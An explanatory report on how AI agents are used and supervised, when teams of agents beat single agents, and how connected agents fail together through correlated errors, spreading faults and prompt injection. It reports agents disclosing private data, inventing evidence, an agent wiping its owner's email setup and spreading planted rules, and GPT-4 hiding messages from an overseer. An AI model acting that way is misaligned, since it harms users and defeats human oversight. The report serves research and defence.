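Agents mostly work on software. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. Of these tools, 67% were for software and other IT work, and servers for this kind of work accounted for 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service had 18% of the tools but about 5% of the downloads.

The tools also increasingly let agents change things. Stein divides them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which do things such as editing files or sending emails. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported work with moderate consequences, such as managing computer systems, but finance was an exception. The number of servers that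 could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

However, a download shows only that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight tools for clicking and typing and two for reading pages, someone who installs it only to read pages adds eight to the count of action tools and two to the count of perception tools. The 65% is therefore a better measure of the abilities people give their agents than of what the agents do. Developers are also more likely than others to install tools this way. On Smithery, a service that recorded uses instead of downloads, IT tools made up 80% of uses.

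Anthropic's study avoids this problem by examining the tool calls themselves. In a sample of 998,481 calls by agents of Anthropic's customers, nearly 50% were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Even this figure probably overstates software's share of agents. If one agent makes 200 calls to repair a program and another makes five to book a table, software accounts for half the agents but 98% of the calls. Software is by far the largest use in both studies, although computing and mathematical jobs employ less than 2% of the world's workers.

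### How closely people supervise them

In Anthropic's data, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often could not see what happened outside the request, so some of the actions may have been simulated and some may have had extra human review. If 0.8% is right, a billion tool calls would include 8 million irreversible ones. Having a person involved doesn't always give much protection, since most testers in Anthropic's other study approved a clearly dangerous command.

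The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling slightly. METR's tests had already suggested that the models could do tasks that take people several hours, so Anthropic concluded that users were giving agents less freedom than they could handle. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people.

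As users gained experience, they gave agents more freedom. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started intervening when something looked wrong. These figures predate Anthropic's switch to automated checks, so agents probably run for longer without a person's approval today.

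### Many agents, few deliberate teams

Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, except in coding tools. Their consultations suggest that this is partly because companies weigh the freedom they give agents against the risk. Internally, companies let agents help with coding, research and scheduling, where an employee can check the result. For customers, they build agents with narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering questions from an approved handbook. Even most of the start-ups Reid and colleagues knew of were selling agents with narrow jobs.

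Some of these customer systems contain several agents, but the agents seldom work together in complicated ways. For example, one agent might identify a billing question and pass the customer's full message to a billing agent. Often only one agent is active at a time, so they have little chance to misunderstand or obstruct one another. These findings come from conversations with a small selection of companies, which may not have included firms with more experimental systems.

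## When do teams of agents do better than a single agent?

Teams of agents tend to do better than a single agent when a task splits into parts that agents can work on separately, such as searching many sources, and the user can pay for several times as many tokens. When each step depends on the one before, a team with the same budget as a single agent usually does no better and sometimes does much worse. Companies that avoid connecting their agents may therefore not be losing much.

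### Four ways to arrange a team

The simplest team makes several independent attempts at the whole task, then takes a vote or passes the answers to a checker. If each of five attempts has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, more than half are right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to 32%, so voting can make things worse. Agents built on the same model also tend to share errors, which weakens voting. A checker that recognises correct answers, such as a set of software tests, needs only one correct attempt, and five attempts at 40% include at least one 92% of the time. The agents share only their finished answers, so if one finds a useful document, the other four may never see it.

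In a second arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task, sends each worker a description of its part and combines their reports. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, built a harness in which workers see neither the full task nor one another's conversations. This keeps each context short, but the result depends heavily on the description. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an orchestrator that told its workers to research "the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. A worker can also leave out of its report a fact that matters only in combination with what another worker found.

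Agents can also work as a chain of specialists. For example, one gathers evidence, the next estimates a probability and the last writes the answer. Each agent receives the previous agent's result but may not learn how uncertain that result is. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain that produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

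Finally, agents can work as peers that message one another or share a workspace. In *AgentFugue* (2026), peers exchange progress while still searching, so one agent's discovery can help the others immediately. But sharing early makes their answers less independent. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

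### Forty searches or forty steps

Suppose a user wants the name of the finance chief at each of 40 companies. Each search takes a minute and adds 1,500 tokens to a context that starts with 2,000. A single agent needs 40 minutes and reads 1.25 million tokens, as in the earlier 40-turn example.

An orchestrator could instead give ten companies to each of four workers. Each worker reads 87,500 tokens, or 350,000 in total. With 200-token assignments and 500-token reports, the orchestrator reads another 6,800 tokens over two turns. If writing the assignments and combining the reports take a minute each, the team finishes in 12 minutes and reads less than a third as much as the single agent. Caching would make the single agent's rereading cheaper but wouldn't shorten its 40-minute run.

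Now suppose the user wants to trace a painting back through its last 40 owners, and each sale record names only the previous owner. The second worker can't start until the first has identified the tenth owner, so the workers have to take turns. The searches still take 40 minutes, and the handovers add a few more minutes.

The team also has to decide how much information each worker passes on. If each one receives everything the earlier workers read, the team reads the same 1.25 million tokens as a single agent, plus the messages. If each receives only a name, the team reads far less, but it may confuse two collectors with the same name because the address that distinguished them was in an earlier record. A mistake like this about the sixth owner makes every later step wrong, while getting one finance chief wrong affects only one of the 40 answers.

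Independent attempts could still help trace the painting's owners. If each step is 99% reliable, an agent traces all 40 owners correctly 67% of the time. If five agents each traced the whole chain separately, a majority would be right 79% of the time, at five times the cost.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from that context. Since the messages contain only what the agents took from the context, a result called the data processing inequality applies:

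*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. An agent with the full context can do at least as well as an agent that sees only the message, because it could write the message itself and answer from that.

The argument requires the single agent to make perfect use of its context, but real models overlook things in long or noisy text. It also requires the single agent to have all the information the team has. Workers with separate context windows can together read more text than fits in one window, so the inequality has little bearing on very large searches.

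Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. They tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the best team was 0.3 percentage points behind. Teams clearly did better with 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. A chain of agents also beat the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, but not when they added irrelevant sentences instead. The agents had no tools, so these results may not apply to web research or programming.

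Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared agents that did have tools. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements. In the arrangement in the last column, the system joined the agents' outputs without voting on them or checking them.

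| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Software problems | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial questions divide naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but crafting tasks don't. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the item. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting between agents, and used up much of its budget on messages. A team of peers scored 35% on web research and 66% on office tasks, slightly better than a single agent on both. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so differences of a few points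 there mean little.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve. This is plausible, but the statistical support weakened when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure is an estimate of extra work based on records of the runs. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

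The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as teams with an orchestrator, although both succeeded about 46% of the time. The matched total therefore can't include every token the teams used. Extra computation may explain part of the gain in finance, but not why teams did so badly at crafting.

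### Comparisons in which teams spend more

Teams usually cost more to run than a single agent, but they can perform better. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

The single agent did not have the same token budget as the team. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Much of the team's advantage probably came from using more tokens. A team can still be useful if a single agent would fill its context window before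 it could use that many.

Teams still help newer models with web research. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a team scored 13.35 percentage points higher than a single agent running in a basic loop. However, on a benchmark that rewards sustained reasoning, a single agent in a different harness scored 39.9% and the team scored 35.8%.

Samway and colleagues tested teams built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The agents had to recreate 200 programs that they could run but whose code they couldn't see. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers deliberately did not match budgets, so we can't tell from the experiment whether several attempts by a single agent would have done as well for the same money.

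It does give good evidence about which work to share. When the orchestrator shared only the planning with workers, then wrote and tested the code itself, the results were as good as when it shared all three stages, at half the cost. Planning here meant finding out how the original program behaved, and workers could investigate different features separately. A strong orchestrator with cheap models as planners got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the added cost, but with cheap models as programmers it did worse than the strong model alone. Beyond four workers, extra programmers stopped helping because they split the code into more files for the orchestrator to combine. On another benchmark, which supplied an outline of each program, sharing the programming helped most, though that test had only 16 tasks.

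A bigger budget doesn't guarantee a better result. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design teams of agents. It compared the teams with a majority vote among five answers from one model. The teams cost up to ten times as much and usually did worse, except on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper classes the vote as a single-agent method, but it is also the simplest of the four arrangements above, so the result is better evidence against elaborate teams than against using several instances.

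Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed a team by hand for a task that is easy to split into independent parts. Given tables of share prices and several investors' trades, the team had to work out which investor could reach a profit target first or last. Different agents handled different investors, and ordinary code compared the results. This team did better than both the vote and the automatic designs, except with the older GPT-4o.

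### The cost of each extra agent

An orchestrator with *n* workers needs *n* links, but *n* peers that can all message one another need *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Five peers have 10 links and a hundred have 4,950. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents took 11.4 turns, peers 26.1, and teams with an orchestrator 27.7. Teams with both an orchestrator and messages between workers took 44.3 turns and did no better. When the total budget is fixed, turns used for messages leave less for the task.

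The best team size depends on the model. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped benefiting at a smaller team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, though the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew. Some products allow much larger teams. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Kimi K2.6 can divide a task among up to 300 sub-agents, whereas Claude Code's documentation warns of diminishing returns beyond a handful.

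Working in parallel doesn't always save time either. Anthropic ran workers and searches in parallel and cut the time for complex research by up to 90%. But Samway and colleagues' programming teams took 3.5 times as long as a single agent when the orchestrator waited for its workers. When the orchestrator kept working, the teams took only 1.4 times as long but scored about 6 points lower, often because it acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. More detailed instructions closed the gap in scores, but the teams then took 3.1 times as long.

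Some of these costs come from using a team when none is needed. Anthropic's early orchestrators sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, so its engineers added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and two to four to make a comparison. In *MS-Eval* (2026), one design used sub-agents in 61% of the tasks that didn't need them. Of eight leading models tested with a better design, only Kimi K3 beat a single agent on all three of performance, efficiency and cost.

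In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems, mostly built on models from the GPT-4 era. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The failure rates don't show that teams are worse than single agents, because the researchers did not run single agents on an equal budget. But poor design and inadequate checking could also affect a single agent, so replacing a team with one agent would not remove every cause of failure.

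### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 a far larger team, of about 10,000 agents, solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down by reaching infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The team found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check.

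OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and put them into new prompts, including those for the group that succeeded. The effort combined separate attempts, messages between agents, and central direction, some of it by people. OpenAI has not explained how the 10,000 agents divided the work within their group.

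The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have worked alone for long stretches. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs never exchanged a message unless many messages went to several agents at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

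The proof shows that a team of this size can work on one hard problem for days and produce a correct result, so communication overhead doesn't always overwhelm large teams. But OpenAI reported no comparison with other ways of using the same computation, so we can't tell whether the team did better than those would have. One agent writing at the same average speed would have needed about 100 years to produce as much text, so a fairer comparison would be with 10,000 agents that never exchanged messages, or with 100 agents given more time.

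Other things changed along with the number of agents. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further trained version of the model during the effort. The agents' proof also relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, the two had already found a way to make a flow break down by combining infinitely many simpler flows, but the force they needed wasn't smooth.

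How much help the agents had is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

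Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well. A computer can check each proof, so one success is enough even if thousands of other attempts fail. A company that asked 10,000 agents for a business strategy would have no comparable way to find the best strategy.

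## Why can agents that are safe alone fail together?

Agents that work well separately can fail as a group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example from 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program always charged 1% less than its rival and the other 30% more. Either rule is reasonable against a seller with a steady price, but together they raise the price by almost 29% each round, so a $30 book passes $24 million after 54 rounds.

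Testing either program alone would have found nothing wrong. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that the same applies to language-model agents, because single-agent evaluations can't predict hazards such as cascading failures. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that correlated failures can arise even when each agent follows its own rules. Both papers summarise earlier work rather than report an experiment, but researchers have since attacked real groups of agents to see what happens.

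### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to follow the US convention of moving right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow the Indian convention of moving left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but in simulations the pair failed to clear a path 31 times out of 40, compared with 2 out of 40 for models without this training.

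Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In a test of 15 models, agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. This can happen when every agent works as intended, because catching more fish serves each agent's principal until the lake is empty.

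Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. For example, pricing programs at rival German petrol stations appear to have colluded. Collusion could defeat safety measures that rely on one model to watch another. In one experiment, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text for another model to decode, and an equally capable overseer missed them 26% of the time.

These definitions assume that agents pursue their goals competently. Hammond and colleagues discuss errors and security weaknesses separately, among seven risk factors that can lead to failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the February 2025 announcement of the work, noted that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Most of the newer evidence is about errors and security. Such failures can affect many agents, either because a common cause affects them all or because a fault spreads from one to the next.

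### Are copies one agent or many?

The most obvious reason for agents to fail together is that they share the same weights. We can treat a million instances of one model as one agent or as a million, depending on what we want to predict.

To predict a particular action, we have to look at the individual instance. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a researcher asked each of two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Instances can also confuse themselves with one another. Another agent in the study, Flux, mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy, and for about six minutes posted its source code in public to compare the two.

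The weights matter more for predicting errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had teams of instances of 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. On each question, all instances of a model shared a typical error, and their deviations from it were almost independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging 30 instances therefore removes most of the random variation but not the typical error. Shared instructions can have a similar effect. When the prompt varied between runs, the errors of instances in the same run had a correlation of up to 0.65 for one model.

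Shared weights may also affect how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues consider an agent in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the opponent is a near-copy, the agent might reason that both will probably make the same choice, so it should cooperate. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning, but others object that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. If agents do reason this way, copies could cooperate without exchanging a message, which would be welcome in a negotiation but not when one copy is supposed to check the other.

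Under the loop definition, each instance running its own loop is a separate agent, but a million such agents don't make a million independent judgements.

### What correlation does to a large group

A short calculation gives the number of independent judgements they do provide. Suppose each of *n* agents makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is *n*σ² from the individual errors plus ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

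σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error as a multiple of σ.

| Correlation ρ | 1 agent | 100 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of only 0.1, averaging the answers of a million agents is about as reliable as averaging those of ten independent agents, and hardly more reliable than averaging those of a hundred agents with the same correlation.

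Suppose a million tax agents each handle one return, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are independent, the total error in the country's tax revenue has a standard deviation of $100,000. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about $32 million. Testing one agent would show a standard deviation of $100 in both cases, so the test couldn't distinguish a harmless collection of agents from a costly one.

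### How similar are different models' errors?

Different models often make the same errors, which limits how much companies can reduce this problem by using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

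Newer models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured ρ itself for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. It averaged 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set. Choosing models from different families made little difference on the harder set, where ρ averaged 0.38 across families and 0.40 within them. If ρ stayed at 0.38 for any number of agents, averaging their answers would never reduce error more than averaging those of about 2.6 independent agents.

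Even these figures can understate how often every model fails at once. In a larger test, all 67 of Chen's models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that used the correlation between every pair predicted that they would all miss only 2.3%. Although 17 is a small number, the 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% excludes that prediction. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the shared misses.

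A vote among different models can also do worse than the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

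The models in all these tests answered the same questions, but agents doing different jobs for different people should usually make less correlated errors. A million tax agents might all misread the same form, but they wouldn't all misjudge one client's unusual expenses. The measured correlations are most relevant when many agents make the same decision, or when one agent checks another's work.

Hiring is an example of many agents making the same decision. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Shared errors probably don't explain the whole gap, because accurate models would also agree about applicants who are clearly unsuited to the job.

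### How a fault spreads

A spreading fault, unlike an error in shared weights, starts in one agent and needs links to reach others. How far it spreads depends on *R*, the average number of new agents to which each affected agent passes the fault. If *R* is below one, the fault dies out after affecting an average of 1/(1 − *R*) agents. If *R* is above one, the fault may still die out early by chance, but otherwise the number of newly affected agents grows by a factor of *R* each round until few unaffected agents remain.

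Suppose an agent acts on a misleading message 10% of the time, and forwards it to all its contacts when it does. With five contacts, each affected agent spreads the fault to 0.5 others on average (*R* = 0.5), and the fault reaches an average of two agents, including the first. With 15 contacts, *R* is 1.5. In a large enough network, the fault could then reach a million new agents per round after about 34 rounds, which is less than three hours if a round takes five minutes. The agent acts on misleading messages at the same rate in both networks, so testing it alone can't determine whether it is safe to connect.

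Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation with up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image spread through routine interactions. The number of steps it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so making such a network ten times as large adds a fixed number of steps.

Accidental errors can also build up as agents pass on information. The same researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about each version. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That averages to a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which an editor who saw only one rewrite could easily miss.

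### Prompt injection

An attacker can introduce a fault on purpose through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction. The text could be in an email, a web page or a message from another agent. This can work because the model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as tokens in the same context. Training teaches the model which parts to obey, but the model can still get this wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that developers can fix.

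Developers can make successful prompt injection much rarer. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found that GPT-4o and some smaller models were vulnerable to it, while leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune. Near immunity is enough for most agents working alone, but it may not be enough in a highly connected network. If each agent falls for 1% of such messages and forwards those to 200 others, each compromised agent compromises two more on average (an *R* of 2), and the attack spreads.

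### Attacks on a network of 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes test attacks on a live internal platform with over 100 agents. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and each acted on behalf of a person. A timer activated them every few minutes. They could post on a forum, message one another, trade goods and send money, and they had been interacting for weeks before the tests. They also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

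In one test, researchers sent a message to a single agent in a group of six. All six disclosed private data and passed the message on. It returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, using more than 100 model calls, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so *R* was about one, and the message persisted without multiplying.

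In another test, the attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and encouraged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. One agent objected and received more downvotes than upvotes. Other attacks used fake accounts that vouched for one another, or an innocent agent as a go-between. The go-between rephrased the attacker's request, so the agent that disclosed its principal's medical schedule had no sign of who wanted it.

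Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these failures. This seems too strong for the six-agent test, since an agent that reveals private data because a stranger asked is unsafe on its own, and one message would have shown it. The false accusation is better evidence that individually safe agents can fail together. One agent commenting on a popular post does little harm, but comments from 42 agents made the accusation look well supported. The researchers don't give overall success rates, so the tests show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

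Some agents also became harder to attack. One began posting security warnings, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect private data. Another wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. So caution can spread through the same links as a fault, though only a few agents started it. We can't tell how much of the resistance the statement caused without a similar network whose agents never saw it.

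### Two weeks of Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues studied fewer agents in more detail. They used OpenClaw to set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them email, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases in which agents failed and five in which they mostly resisted.

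Several failures involved only one agent. An agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner. It also wiped its owner's email setup to protect another researcher's secret, but the secret remained on the mail server. Ash wasn't safe alone, so we can learn little about groups from these cases.

Other failures required more than one agent. After a researcher planted harmful rules in Ash's memory, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and shared the rules with another agent unprompted. In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other, and they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than a long coding task would, but nothing in their instructions would have made them stop.

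One of the successes could easily have been a correlated failure. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat and email accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had relied on the chat account that the email said was stolen. If the warning had been true, both would have made the same mistake, and agreeing would have made them more confident in it.

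The agents also defended themselves and each other. One refused every attempt to make it spread harmful instructions. Doug and Mira discussed the request to move a file. Doug warned that the same researcher had been testing them both, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests from then on.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures were possible, so they didn't estimate how often agents fail. Their software was also new and unreliable, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The results are a better guide to what can go wrong in a hurried installation than to how a well-run company's agents behave.

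### How much can ordinary precautions contain?

Companies already depend on employees who make mistakes, and a few who are dishonest. They manage this by limiting what each person can do, having someone else check important decisions, and not relying on a single adviser. The same precautions would arguably contain most failures among agents.

Limited permissions are probably the most useful of these. An agent without access to medical records can't disclose them, however convincing the request. Limits on messages also reduce *R*. In the earlier example, a cap of nine contacts would lower *R* from 1.5 to 0.9, and the average fault would reach ten agents instead of possibly millions. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how far and how fast messages can travel, quarantining suspicious ones, and recording who sent what to whom. Its platform already limited agents' actions, and those limits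 eventually stopped the circulating message, but only after all six agents had disclosed private data.

Better engineering can also fix some specific weaknesses. When a researcher changed their display name to the name of Ash's owner, Ash noticed in the channel where they had been talking but not in a new private one. Storing the owner's permanent user ID in Ash's instructions would partly solve this. Shapira and colleagues think that other problems, including the mixing of instructions and data, may require a different design.

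A second check helps less than one might expect if both checkers are language models. If each accepts a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims, and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of false claims. If their misses have a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but improving the checkers so that each misses 7% reduces it to 2.8%.

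Using models from different families may achieve even less in practice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to label claims as true or false from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models in groups selected for diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than models in equally capable groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

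Diversity is still worth having when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Chen found that a diverse group of models outperformed a group of similar models of equal quality. But diversity can make miscoordination worse, as it did for the drivers with different conventions. A company might therefore want its agents to share rules for working together but use a different kind of check for important decisions, such as a program that tests the result or a person with time to examine it.

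Some failures remain even if every company takes these precautions. An attack that passes through agents at several companies may look like an ordinary request to each of them, and no single company's records will show the whole chain. Permissions also don't prevent harm that consists entirely of permitted actions. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is a nuisance when one person does it, but if 10,000 people's assistants do it, the restaurants are fully booked in the morning and half empty at night. The assistants could run on different models and never exchange a message, and checking any one of them would show that it had done what its user wanted.

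## Do agents coordinate without being told to?

The restaurant assistants fill every table without taking notice of one another. Agents can also coordinate, which means adjusting their actions to fit those of other agents. When they can see or remember what others chose, they readily settle on a common choice, even if nobody asks them to. There is much less evidence that agents divide up work and take risks for a group without being told to. The clearest case comes from July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company's computers together.

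### Settling on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. For each game, software picks two agents at random and shows each a list of ten letters, shuffled so that no letter gains from its position. Each agent chooses a letter. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes both players' choices in its last five games and the points it won or lost. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points, but doesn't mention a wider group or identify the partner.

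In the first game every memory is empty, so two agents with no favourite letter match about one time in ten. After that, they use their memories to choose. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. When two partners fail and both switch, they have only swapped letters, but each probably meets someone else next. If M happens to be slightly more common, agents who choose it succeed more often and keep it, which makes it more common still.

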